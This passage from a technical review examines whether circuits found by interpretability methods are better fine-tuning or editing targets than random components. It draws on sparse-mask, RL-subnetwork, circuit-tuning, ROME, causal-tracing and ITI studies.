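Training 0.001% of the parameters gave a score less than one point lower in the largest model, where that is about 130,000 parameters, and over five points lower in the smallest, where it is about 1,250.

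The averages hide some variation, because some datasets don't reveal differences between the methods. On a pronoun task, 7 of these 15 combinations of model and method scored exactly 63.5, which suggests that the models gave the same answer to every question. SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer to a question in a passage, is more informative. The smallest model's score there fell from 62.4 with full fine-tuning to 41.9 with the sparsest mask, while the largest model's fell only from 87.3 to 86.0.

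When Xu and Zhang tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to classify film reviews, the best learning rate was 0.000001 for full fine-tuning, 0.0001 for a 1% mask, 0.001 for a 0.1% mask and 0.01 for a 0.01% mask. These increases match the $1/p$ rule exactly. The best rate for the 0.001% mask was 0.05, half of what the rule predicts, and the match was looser on other tasks.

Xu and Zhang explain why such large steps don't destabilize training. Masking flattens the loss surface: the Hessian restricted to the trainable parameters has smaller eigenvalues. For linear regression, they prove that these eigenvalues shrink roughly in proportion to $p$. The largest stable learning rate is inversely proportional to the largest eigenvalue, so it grows roughly as $1/p$.

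Xu and Zhang also found that sparser masks end up farther from the starting parameters, even though fewer parameters move. An extension of the toy model shows why. If $k$ interchangeable parameters together have to close a gap of 1, each moves by $1/k$, and the Euclidean distance from the start is $1/\sqrt{k}$. That distance is 0.1 for a hundred parameters and 1 for a single parameter. With a small learning rate, training with a sparse mask ends before the parameters have moved far enough, and Xu and Zhang confirmed that longer training makes up for small steps.

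### Is there a special subset in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning typically has a model produce answers and raises the probability of those that earn a high reward. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) seemed to provide evidence for a special subset of parameters in this kind of training. It reports that between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters in published models were the same before and after training. It also describes training the starting model again, this time updating only the parameters that had changed in a full run. With a method called PRIME, the resulting model scored 72.2% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 69.8% for the model from the full run, and the two models had almost identical parameters.

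When Mukherjee and colleagues changed only the random seed, about 60% of the parameters changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. Training may be repeatedly changing the same hidden circuit, but their main experiments compare training the subset with full fine-tuning, not with training a random subset of the same size. They also chose the subset by checking which parameters had changed by the end of a successful run.

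Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that much of the apparent sparsity comes from rounding. The models store their weights in a 16-bit format with few digits of precision, so a very small change to a weight disappears. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity vanished. But they also found that the visible changes fall in similar places across runs, even with different data and algorithms.

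To find out where that pattern comes from, Zhu and colleagues rotated the value and output matrices in two layers of a 4-billion-parameter model so that the rotations cancelled and the model's computation stayed exactly the same. In one of the layers they also shuffled the order of the heads. They then trained the model again. In the altered layers, the overlap with the original run's changes dropped to chance level, while in the other layers it stayed high. The individual weights that training changes therefore depend on both the computation and how the weights happen to encode it. This is a reason for caution about conclusions drawn from subsets of individual weights, but it applies less to whole heads, because a rotation inside a head leaves the head's overall function intact.

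*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov, 2026) provides the missing random control. It used reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers to train three Qwen models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems and a name-sorting task. For each of several tasks, it tested 20 random masks that each covered 1% of the parameters. Nearly all matched or beat full fine-tuning. The learning rates again followed the $1/p$ rule at first, at 100 times the full fine-tuning rate for 1% masks and 1,000 times for 0.1% masks.

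Adewuyi and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning needs to move a model in only a few directions, and that almost any large enough random set of parameters can produce that movement. In one run, they estimated that the gradients effectively spanned 44 dimensions, out of 490 million parameters. They computed this from 150 gradients, which can't span more than 150 dimensions, so the estimate is low partly because of the method. They also assume that no small group of parameters dominates any of the important directions, which they concede is hard to verify.

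### Where small subsets fail

Masks of the same size don't all work equally well. Xu and Zhang also tried masks that selected whole columns of a weight matrix, which did worse than masks of scattered entries and lost accuracy faster as they shrank. Adewuyi and colleagues got worse results from training only the first or only the last layer than from training a random 1% of the whole model. Zhu and colleagues tried training only the half of the weights that dominate a simplified (low-rank) version of each weight matrix. This gave the worst results of the masks they tried, clearly worse than training the other half.

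The number of trained parameters also matters, especially with more data. With 1,000 examples of a reading-comprehension task, Xu and Zhang's 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 68.8% when a mask limited training to 0.01% of its parameters and 67.6% with full fine-tuning. With all 27,300 examples, it scored 74.5% with the mask and 81.2% with full fine-tuning. In Adewuyi and colleagues' experiments, performance fell sharply when masks limited training to 0.01% of the parameters or less, and training collapsed more often with sparse masks than with full fine-tuning.

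Nur'aini and colleagues gained little from training a very small but non-random set of parameters, the LayerNorm parameters of their smaller Llama model. Average accuracy on sentiment in four regional languages of Indonesia rose from 49.8% to 50.7%, whereas training the circuit's heads without LayerNorm raised it to 54.2%. LayerNorm training may work better with other settings, since they did not search extensively for the best settings for each method, and very small sets seem to need much higher learning rates.

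The gain can also be small when the model starts out weak at the task. The same Llama model was only 44% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another in four other languages, a task with three possible answers, and tuning its circuit added about two points. Nur'aini and colleagues conclude that sparse tuning can't reliably create an ability that the model lacks. The small size of the subset was probably not the problem here, because accuracy was only 34% after full fine-tuning, about the level of guessing. Xu and Zhang likewise attribute the success of random masks to what the model learned in pretraining, and say that training so few parameters would not be enough for pretraining itself.

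Random masks are strong evidence that the choice of individual parameters often matters little, but weaker evidence for capacity recruitment, because they scatter the trainable parameters across the model. Adewuyi and colleagues' masks include 1% of every weight matrix, and so about 1% of the weights in any circuit. Two of these masks share almost no parameters, but both could work by adjusting the same heads. The mask has to exclude all of the circuit's components to distinguish editing the circuit from recruiting other components, as when Nur'aini and colleagues trained random heads from outside the circuit.

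## Do tuned circuits beat equally large sets of other components?

When researchers have trained both a circuit and an equally large set of other components, the two have usually reached similar task accuracy. Circuits did better at preserving some other abilities, but not consistently.

### What does the mask add?

*Constructive Circuit Amplification* reports gains of up to 11.4 percentage points from training only selected components. The task is GSM-Symbolic, a collection of school-level word problems built from 100 templates with 50 versions each. The method has four steps:

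1. Collect a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. One comes from greedy decoding, where the model always takes its most probable next token, and the other from random sampling.
2. Find the *pivotal token* in the sampled solution. The researchers give the model longer and longer beginnings of that solution and let it finish greedily each time. The pivotal token is the first one that flips the final answer between right and wrong.
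3. Learn a mask that selects the components that favour the right token over the wrong one at that point.
4. Train only the selected components for 50 steps on the same pairs of tokens.

In one problem about absent pupils, the solution could continue after "6 girls were absent, but" with "the", which led to the right answer, or with "no", which led to a wrong one. The mask should pick out components that make the model more likely to write "the".

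To learn the mask, the researchers give each component a number $m$ between 0 and 1 and multiply its output $h$ by $1 + m$, so a component with $m = 1$ has its output doubled. They then minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big(\text{logit}_{\text{right}} - \text{logit}_{\text{wrong}}\big) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

The first term rewards a larger gap between the two tokens, and the second applies a penalty of $\lambda$ for each component the mask selects.

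Doubling an MLP neuron's output has the same effect as doubling its output weights, so the search tests a particular weight change and selects components for which that change helps. Training then increases the same logit gap on the same examples. This selection method therefore favours trainable components even more directly than attribution patching does. It doesn't show that the original model depends on those components, and the paper reports no ablations of them.

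To see what the mask contributes, the researchers also ran the last step without it, so that every component could change. The scores below are percentages of 2,000 test problems, averaged over three seeds for the masked and unmasked versions:

| Model | Before training | Selected components | All components | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 80.7 | 88.1 | 87.5 | 85.0 |
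| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 41.1 | 52.5 | 53.2 | 57.9 |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 74.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 79.7 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 73.9 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 74.6 |

The mask made little difference to accuracy. Training the selected components did slightly better in two models and slightly worse in the other two. The largest gain, 12.1 points, came from training without a mask.

The choice of training examples mattered more. A simpler version of the method used the first token at which the two solutions differ, whether or not it affected the answer. Training on the pivotal token instead, without a mask, added 2.2 to 3.0 points in each of the four models. Much of the method's success therefore seems to come from training on the point where a solution goes wrong.

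The comparison with LoRA is harder to interpret. LoRA did better on two models and worse on two, but it was trained on the ordinary training problems instead of the pairs of tokens. Its results also depended heavily on the learning rate. On the larger Gemma model, it scored 85.0% at a rate of 0.00003 but 66.8% at 0.00005, well below the model's score before fine-tuning. A difference between the two methods could come from the data, the loss, the settings or the location of the update.

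The unmasked run shows that a small set of components is *enough* to produce most of the gain. A different small set might also be enough, as Xu and Zhang's random masks were on other tasks. The paper doesn't include a random mask of the same size, which would be needed to test this.

How the researchers measured size would also matter. The paper reports that the mask for the larger Gemma model covers 0.17% of components, but it counts a single MLP neuron and a whole query head as one component each. On average, the mask selected 337 query heads, 194 key heads, 135 value heads and 649 neurons. Going by the model's published dimensions, the mask covers about half of the query heads and nearly 7% of the parameters. The same number of components drawn at random would be almost entirely neurons and contain far fewer parameters, so a fair control would have to match the types of component as well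 as their number.

### Circuit heads against other heads

Nur'aini and colleagues did train equally large sets of other components. They looked for a circuit that classifies the sentiment of Indonesian texts as negative, neutral or positive, then trained it on small numbers of texts in Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese or Minangkabau, four regional languages of Indonesia. If the circuit handles sentiment in Indonesian, training it might be a good way to teach the model the same task in a related language.

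Ordinary texts have no obvious corrupted version, so the researchers adapted CD-T to work without one. They computed each head's average output over 75 Indonesian texts with the three labels in equal numbers. On another 75 texts that the model had labelled correctly, they separated each head's output into this average and a deviation from it, and followed the deviation through the model. They scored a head by how far its deviation $\beta$ pushed the model towards the correct label $y_c$:

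$$\text{score} = \frac{\beta \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}, \qquad v = W_U(y_c) - \text{average of } W_U(y) \text{ over the other labels}$$

Here $W_U(y)$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of label $y$. The score is positive when the head supports the correct label and negative when it supports the wrong ones.

They worked backward from the output in three rounds, first selecting the highest-scoring tenth of the heads and then looking for heads that fed into those. They then removed heads when doing so improved a weighted sum of faithfulness (70%) and knockout effect (30%) and lowered faithfulness by no more than two points. On average, this left 63 of the 512 heads in a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, and 53 of the 672 in one with about 3 billion.

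The researchers compared the circuit with three controls, matched by number of heads: the least relevant heads (those with negative scores), heads with scores near zero, and random heads from outside the circuit. In every case the researchers also trained the LayerNorm parameters. They trained on 25, 50, 75 or 100 texts with four seeds each and tested on 400 texts per language. The table sets the resulting accuracy, averaged over the four regional languages, beside the knockout effect on Indonesian in the original model:

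| Heads | Knockout effect, 1B | Accuracy after training, 1B | Knockout effect, 3B | Accuracy after training, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 52.8% | 54.4% | 53.9% | 58.7% |
| Least relevant | 3.9% | 53.2% | 31.3% | 59.7% |
| Near zero | 1.8% | 50.5% | 9.8% | 58.0% |
| Random, outside the circuit | 14.1% | 53.6% | 4.3% | 58.7% |

Before training, the smaller model scored 49.8% and the larger one 30.1%.

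In the larger model, ablating the circuit removed more than half of the accuracy on Indonesian, while ablating the random heads removed about 4% of it. Yet training either set led to the same accuracy on the regional languages, and training the least relevant heads led to accuracy one point higher than training the circuit. The scores after training therefore do not show which heads the model had relied on.

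In the smaller model, the circuit scored highest, but it beat the random heads by only 0.8 points. This lead is much smaller than the sampling error, which is about 2.5 points for 400 texts in one language, and Nur'aini and colleagues report averages without their spread across seeds. The results also varied by language. The circuit beat the random heads on Javanese (63.5% against 61.8%) but trailed them on Buginese (42.9% against 44.5%). On Acehnese, training any of the four sets made the model worse.

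The circuit's large knockout effect on Indonesian is partly a result of selection, because the researchers removed heads partly to increase that effect. Selection can't explain the whole difference between the circuit and the random heads, though, because the circuit also had larger knockout effects on the four regional languages, which weren't used in the selection. In the larger model, these effects were between 9% and 33% for the circuit, compared with between −1% and 6% for the random heads.

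Part of the gain in the larger model may have little to do with sentiment. Its accuracy before training was 30.1%, which is lower than guessing among three labels would give, and only 19% on Buginese. The model had to write out one of the permitted labels within three tokens, so it may often have classified the text correctly but answered in the wrong form. Training on sentiment also raised its accuracy at sorting Indonesian texts by *topic* from 20.0% to 68.5% when the circuit was trainable, although none of the training texts had topic labels. This is most likely because the model learned to answer with a single label. Many sets of heads could probably learn that, which would help to explain why the four scores are so similar.

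### Is it editing or recruitment?

Nur'aini and colleagues interpret training the circuit as mechanism editing, and suggest that the gains from training other heads may come from capacity recruitment. The random heads in the larger model are the strongest evidence for recruitment, because ablating them had almost no effect but training them worked as well as training the circuit.

The evidence is weaker for the other controls. The least relevant heads in the larger model had a knockout effect of 31.3%, so the model depended on them for something. Training them may have reduced their interference with the correct label, which would be closer to editing than to recruitment. Even a knockout effect near zero leaves some doubt, because backup heads may have taken over. The study has no ablations of the tuned models, so it doesn't show whether the random heads had become important.

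The circuit and the random heads may also have shared some trained weights. In Llama 3.2 models, several heads share the same key and value weights, and the study's parameter counts are consistent with fine-tuning having updated them. If so, training the random heads as a control could sometimes have changed the keys and values used by heads in the circuit.

The circuit was less distinct from random heads on a second task. The researchers trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to judge whether one sentence follows from another, first on 250 English examples and then on a small number of examples in Thai, Vietnamese, Spanish or Chinese. On English, the knockout effect was 43.7% for the circuit and 33.4% for the random heads. Ablating random heads was almost as damaging as ablating the circuit, which suggests that the task depended on heads throughout the model. After training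 in the second language, accuracy averaged 63.5% for the circuit and 64.5% for the three controls, starting from 62.6%. Training the circuit again had no advantage over training the controls, and the evidence that the circuit was the mechanism was weaker than on the first task.

### A random 30% of the model

Seth and colleagues ran a similar comparison with much larger sets. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each way of scoring components, they let the top 30% change and froze the rest. They also trained a random 30%, and the whole model, with the same 500 examples, three passes through the data and the same learning rate. The scores are percentages of 300 test questions:

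| How they scored the components | Top 30% | Random 30% | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBCircuit | 69.7 | 66.7 | 67.7 |
| EAP-IG | 67.0 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| EAP | 65.3 | 65.7 | 68.3 |
| Taylor | 69.0 | 66.3 | 66.3 |

EAP is attribution patching, and EAP-IG is a variant that averages gradients. IBCircuit learns a mask that selects as few components as possible while maintaining task performance. Taylor is a conventional pruning score, not a circuit discovery method.

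The best result for a selected set was IBCircuit's lead of 3.0 points, which amounts to 9 of the 300 questions. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.697 \times 0.303}{300} + \frac{0.667 \times 0.333}{300}} \approx 0.038$$

or 3.8 points, so a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. Both models answered the same questions, and a paired test might be more sensitive. But that would require the number of questions that only one of them got right, which the paper doesn't give. It was also the largest difference of the four, and the largest of several noisy differences tends to overstate the true one.

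The experiment extended to eight scoring methods and a second model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. Over these 16 combinations, the selected components did worse than the random ones by an average of 0.1 percentage points. Seth and colleagues report this as a null result. It is good evidence against a large average advantage, but it doesn't rule out an advantage for one discovery method. The eight methods include scores such as Taylor that don't aim to find circuits, and some combinations share the same random run, so these aren't 16 independent tests of circuits. Every run used the same seed.

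A difference is harder to find when the sets are this large. Like Adewuyi and colleagues' random masks, the control also trained part of any circuit, in this case about 30% of it. With so much of the model trainable, both sets probably had more than enough capacity for the task. Nur'aini and colleagues' controls largely avoided both problems because they covered only about 2.4% of the parameters and left out the circuit's heads.

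BoolQ scores are also hard to interpret here. Before training, the model got 41.3% right, which is worse than chance. Under a standard evaluation procedure, the same model scored 75.5% without any training. The gain of about 25 points may therefore come largely from learning to answer in the expected form. About 62% of the answers in BoolQ are "yes", so a model that had learned only to say "yes" would score close to the trained models. This leaves little room to show that one set of components is better than another at reading the passages.

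The runs come from a larger study by the same team, *Faithfulness is not actionability*, which was under review when the toolkit's paper appeared. The full results for all 16 combinations could show whether IBCircuit also leads in the second model.

### Does retention favour the circuit?

A circuit might be a better place to train even if it leads to no higher accuracy, because training it could do less damage elsewhere. Nur'aini and colleagues base much of their case on this. After training on a regional language, they tested their models on three tasks in Indonesian: the original sentiment task, recognizing one of five emotions, and sorting texts by topic. Each cell gives the accuracy of the smaller model and then that of the larger one:

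| What they trained | Sentiment | Emotion | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5 / 56.0 | 41.3 / 34.5 | 51.3 / 20.0 |
| Circuit | 69.5 / 77.0 | 40.2 / 36.8 | 69.3 / 68.5 |
| Least relevant heads | 69.7 / 76.7 | 32.9 / 34.9 | 69.2 / 58.1 |
| Heads near zero | 65.5 / 76.3 | 39.4 / 30.9 | 58.7 / 45.3 |
| Random heads | 70.3 / 77.1 | 36.1 / 33.5 | 64.3 / 70.3 |
| Everything | 62.4 / 71.5 | 6.1 / 1.0 | 12.2 / 5.0 |
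| LoRA | 73.0 / 73.1 | 41.1 / 38.2 | 48.5 / 32.4 |

The circuit's clearest advantage was on emotion, where it beat all three controls in both models and scored 3 to 4 points above the random heads. On topic, it beat the random heads by 5 points in the smaller model but scored almost 2 points below them in the larger one. On Indonesian sentiment, the random heads did slightly better in both models.

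The researchers also changed Indonesian sentences slightly and checked the smaller model's answers. When the change should have left the sentiment the same, the answer stayed the same for 64.7% of pairs after training the circuit and 64.9% after training random heads. When the change should have reversed the sentiment, the model got both versions right for 79.5% of pairs after training the circuit and 79.3% after training random heads. Training the heads with scores near zero gave the best result on these reversals, 81.9%, but the worst result on the task itself.

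The claim that a circuit handles Indonesian sentiment doesn't clearly predict whether training the circuit on another language will harm that ability more than training other heads. Training the circuit might overwrite some of what it does, while training other heads would leave it unchanged. This is how Nur'aini and colleagues explain why random heads preserved Indonesian sentiment best. But it is equally plausible that heads which already handle sentiment need only small changes, so training them should do the least damage. Neither result is therefore strong evidence for the claim. The difference also disappeared when the researchers kept the LayerNorm parameters frozen, with 71.9% for the circuit and 71.8% for the random heads.

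The circuit's lead on emotion is more persistent. With LayerNorm frozen, the smaller model scored 41.3% after training the circuit and 36.7% after training random heads. But it scored 40.6% after training the heads with scores near zero, so training them preserved the ability almost as well as training the circuit. The lead over random heads may be a practical reason to prefer circuits for this kind of task, but it is far from evidence that the circuit performs sentiment classification.

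"Retention" can also be a misleading name. The models became much better at topic classification after training on sentiment, probably because they had learned the answer format. The opposite may have happened with full fine-tuning. The larger model's emotion score of 1.0% is far below the 20% expected from guessing among five labels, so it must usually have replied with something other than those labels. It may well have answered with the sentiment labels "positive" and "negative", in which case it may not have lost its ability to recognize emotions.

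Perplexity doesn't depend on labels, and it is lower the better a model predicts ordinary text. On Indonesian Wikipedia, the smaller model's perplexity was 14.2 before training, 14.1 after training the circuit and 135.7 after full fine-tuning. So full fine-tuning did damage that model. It raised the larger model's perplexity only from 9.6 to 16.1, even though the emotion score fell almost to zero.

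These perplexity figures don't include the random heads, but Seth and colleagues made the corresponding comparison in English. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 11.05 before training. In the four rows they report, it rose to between 11.6 and 14.1 after training the selected components, between 11.7 and 13.9 after training random ones, and between 14.2 and 22.0 after training everything. They conclude that freezing 70% of the model protected it, regardless of which 70% was frozen.

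The learning rate may account for part of this protection. Both teams used one learning rate for all their methods, but a sparse mask usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning to change the model as much. The masked models may have changed less for that reason alone. This complicates any comparison with full fine-tuning, but it doesn't affect the comparison between a circuit and an equally large set of other components.

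*Constructive Circuit Amplification* likewise reports little damage to other abilities, which it measured with exam questions, general-knowledge questions and questions that invite common misconceptions. When training used the pivotal tokens, no score fell by more than 0.6 points in any of the four models, with or without the mask. The mask did seem to help in one case. When training used the simpler choice of tokens, the larger Gemma model lost 0.4 points on general knowledge with the mask and 4.0 without it. The paper didn't test a random mask, so this benefit could have come from training fewer components rather than from which ones were selected.

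### Where the choice of components matters

The choice of heads mattered in some of these experiments. In Nur'aini and colleagues' smaller model, training the heads with scores near zero improved accuracy by only 0.7 points, compared with 4.6 for the circuit. Training the least relevant heads improved it by 3.4 points, even though knocking them out had a similarly small effect. Heads with strongly negative scores may already push the model toward the wrong label, which training can reverse, while heads with scores near zero have less influence to redirect. If so, a head's influence on the output would be a better guide to its trainability than its contribution to the right answer. In the larger model, however, training the heads with scores near zero worked almost as well as training the others.

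Wang, Hu and colleagues found that layers selected by circuit analysis beat random ones by about five points on arithmetic, the most favourable result for this way of choosing where to train. But they chose the layers after an earlier round of fine-tuning had shown where training made a difference, while the other studies chose components before training them.

Circuits can also clearly beat random components when the experiment removes components instead of training them. Seth and colleagues removed 30% of the attention heads and MLP blocks from the same Llama model and tested it on BoolQ again. The model retained 98.6% of its original accuracy when they kept the components that IBCircuit had scored highest, and 51.9% when they kept a random selection. Other discovery methods did much worse than IBCircuit, with EAP-IG retaining 57.1% and CD-T 50.2%, while Taylor, the conventional pruning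 score, did best with 102.7%. These results also come from one seed, but the gap of nearly 47 points between IBCircuit and the random selection is far too large to be explained by the sampling of test questions. IBCircuit had evidently found components that the model needed for BoolQ, yet its lead in the fine-tuning experiment was an uncertain 3 points.

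## Does locating a computation predict where an edit will work?

Research on model editing has tested a closely related inference more directly. An edit makes one targeted change to a model, for instance so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Researchers have often taken a successful edit as confirmation that they had found where the model stores the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found almost no connection between where a fact seems to be stored and where edits work best.

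### Causal tracing and edits across the layers

*Causal tracing* is a form of activation patching for locating facts. Suppose that a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with probability 0.923. The method then has three steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save its activations.
2. Add random noise to the input vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" drops to 0.001.
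3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved outputs of a few neighbouring MLP layers at one token. If the probability recovers, those outputs carried information about the fact.

The tracing effect at layer $\ell$ is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

$$T_\ell = \frac{p(\text{true answer} \mid \text{noise, layer } \ell \text{ restored}) - p(\text{true answer} \mid \text{noise})}{p(\text{true answer} \mid \text{no noise}) - p(\text{true answer} \mid \text{noise})}$$

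Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. They restored five layers at a time and used the token with the largest effect. They then edited each fact with ROME, which makes a rank-one change to the output weights of a single MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They repeated the edit at nine layers, from the first to the last, and measured how much of the possible rise in the false answer's probability each edit achieved.

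ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J because tracing effects were largest, on average, in the early layers. Edits there achieved 99% of the possible rise, but edits at every other layer tested except the last achieved over 96%, even though tracing placed many facts well away from layer 6, for instance in layers 16 to 20. Among the edits at layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

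To separate the effect of the layer from the effect of tracing, Hase and colleagues fitted a regression for fact $i$ edited at layer $\ell$:

$$\text{score}_{i\ell} = \alpha_\ell + \beta_\ell\, T_{i\ell} + \text{error}$$

Here $\alpha_\ell$ gives each layer its own baseline, and $\beta_\ell$ lets the score rise or fall with the tracing effect. The baselines alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

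These figures partly reflect a ceiling. If nearly every edit outside the last layer succeeds, most of the variance is between the last layer and the others, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But the ceiling can't fully explain the result. Hase and colleagues also measured whether the edit carried over to paraphrases of the prompt. On that measure, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and tracing still added just 2.4 percentage points. They found much the same result both for 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers and when they located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them.

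### Making the edit resemble the tracing

Tracing restores a true answer on a noisy prompt, whereas ROME installs a false answer on a clean one. Tracing might predict edit success better if the edit were more like the tracing, so Hase and colleagues tried four other editing tasks, including erasing a known fact and *Fact Amplification*, which makes the model more confident of a correct answer. They also tried three other editing methods, one that spreads a ROME-style edit over several layers and two that fine-tune either one layer or five, with a limit on how far each weight can move. Across the 20 combinations of task and method, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variance.

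That maximum came from *Fact Forcing*, the task they designed to match causal tracing. Its prompt contains the same noise used in tracing, and the edit has to make the model give the true answer despite the noise. When they fine-tuned five layers, the choice of layers explained 63.4% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 66.6%. Fact Amplification has the same target answer but a clean prompt, and there tracing never added more than 1.1 points. The noise therefore seems to cause the stronger link, plausibly because it removes the fact from the residual stream, so the edit has to restore what tracing restored. Even in Fact Forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

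Edits can work in the "wrong" layer because a change in one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. Hase and colleagues write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues more specifically that if one component passes a feature to another, any MLP layer between them probably contains a direction along which a rank-one edit can change that feature, whether or not the layer helps to recall the fact.

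Tracing can look more useful when results are averaged over many facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best layers to edit (a correlation of 0.98). In another, Dream, edits worked over a much wider range of layers and the correlation was 0.33. The LLaDA result shows that tracing can find a good layer for facts in general, but it doesn't show whether tracing a *particular* fact helps to choose where to edit it, which Hase and colleagues tested with their regression.

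### The best possible edit at a location

ROME was effective almost everywhere. When an edit is less effective, comparing locations can be misleading. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows this with an experiment on truthfulness. The experiment builds on inference-time intervention (ITI), an existing method that trains a simple classifier, or probe, on each attention head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones. ITI selects the heads whose probes are most accurate. While the model writes an answer, ITI shifts the outputs of these heads by the average difference between their values for true and false answers.

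Wang and Veitch tested a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 heads on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Applying ITI to the 16 selected heads made the answers more truthful while keeping them informative. Applying it to random sets of 16 heads often had no noticeable effect. The difference was statistically significant ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), and the comparison looks like the kind of matched control that would support the claim that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

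The comparison has a flaw, though. ITI computes the shift from the same activations that it uses to select the heads. If a head's probe is inaccurate, its estimated shift may be mostly noise, so ITI may fail there because it supplies a bad edit and not because the head is a bad place to edit. Write $V(\ell, e)$ for the model's score after edit $e$ at location $\ell$. The ITI experiment compares $V(\ell, e_{\text{ITI}}(\ell))$ across locations, which mixes the quality of the location with the quality of the edit. To compare the locations themselves, one needs

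$$V^*(\ell) = \max_e V(\ell, e)$$

the score with the best edit that each location allows.

Wang and Veitch approximated this maximum by training. They paired true and false answers to each question and used IPO, a training objective that raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one up to a set margin. For a chosen set of heads $S$ in a layer, the edit has the form

$$r' = r + \langle a, o \rangle \sum_{h \in S} W_h\, b_h$$

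where $r$ is the residual stream after the layer's heads have written to it, $o$ contains the outputs of all heads in the layer, and $W_h$ is the output matrix of head $h$. Training learns the direction $b_h$ that the edit adds through each chosen head, and the vector $a$ that determines how strongly to add it. This is a rank-one LoRA update that can write only through the chosen heads.

Training edits on the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training them on all the heads in the model. But random sets of 16 heads often did just as well, including the sets on which ITI had failed, so this result is weak evidence for the selected heads.

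Sixteen heads might be enough to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch also trained edits at 24 single heads chosen at random. Five of them worked as well as training all the heads, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If the share is similar across the whole model, about 200 heads would work. A random set of 16 would then include at least one of them about 98% of the time, so the success of the random sets would be unsurprising.

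An edit at the selected heads would be about as likely to succeed if they did not encode truthfulness, so its success is little evidence that they do. A gain from fine-tuning is weak evidence for the same reason.

Location still mattered in Wang and Veitch's result, since 19 of the 24 single heads did not match the full training, but probe accuracy was a poor guide to which heads would work. The edits were also less local than "a single head" suggests, because the restriction applies only to $b_h$. In the formula, the strength of the edit can still depend on the outputs of every head in the layer.

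A trained edit tests whether behaviour can be controlled from a location more fairly than a heuristic edit does, but it can't rule out that training recruited capacity the model wasn't already using for the task.

### Evidence that the choice of heads matters

The selected heads did have a slight advantage when Wang and Veitch scored the model on multiple-choice questions instead of judging the answers it wrote. Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, found a larger advantage with a similar method. They trained a fixed vector to add to each chosen head's output and tested three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. These are their average scores on TruthfulQA and two reasoning tasks:

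| Heads that received a trained vector | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 38.5 |
| Random | 69.4 |
| Selected by ITI's probes | 71.9 |
| Selected by LoFiT | 73.4 |

Choosing heads at random achieved about 31 of the 35 points that the best method gained. Whether selected heads do better than random ones depends on the task. Probe-selected heads beat random ones in all three models on TruthfulQA, which Yin and colleagues scored by multiple choice, and on questions about the consequences of an altered fact. Random heads did better in all three on questions about family relationships.

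The heads that LoFiT selected did best, but it selects heads by their response to training. It first trains a scaling factor for every head, then keeps the heads whose factors become largest. Its success shows that some heads are better places to train than others, and that a short trial run can find them. It gives little information about which heads performed the task before training.

### Do tracing and editing answer different questions?

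Hase and colleagues interpret causal tracing as showing where a model carries information about a fact during a run, and editing as showing where a change would best alter the model's answer. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong, since it could correctly locate the information even if an edit works better elsewhere.

If this reply is right, a failed edit doesn't count against a localization claim, but a successful edit can't support the claim either. Hase and colleagues accept this, writing that if the two questions differ, editing experiments "will not provide further evidence for localization conclusions". Similarly, if someone dismisses a circuit's failure to beat random heads because fine-tuning tests something else, they can't then count a success as evidence that the circuit performs the task.

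Wang and Veitch add that much depends on what "localized" means. In the weakest sense, a behaviour is localized wherever an edit can change it, so every successful edit trivially proves localization. In the strongest sense, the location must be unique or at least necessary, which a successful edit doesn't show. They allow that useful meanings may exist in between, but see none that would fit a location no better than a random one.

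### Does better localization restore the link?

Another reply is that causal tracing locates the wrong components. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two stages in recalling a fact such as which sport an athlete plays. In the *lookup* stage, MLP layers add information about the athlete to the residual stream. In the *extraction* stage, later components pick out the sport and turn it into an answer. Methods that score components by their effect on the output tend to select extraction components. If an edit changes only extraction components, the original fact remains in the residual stream, and a differently worded question may still bring it out.

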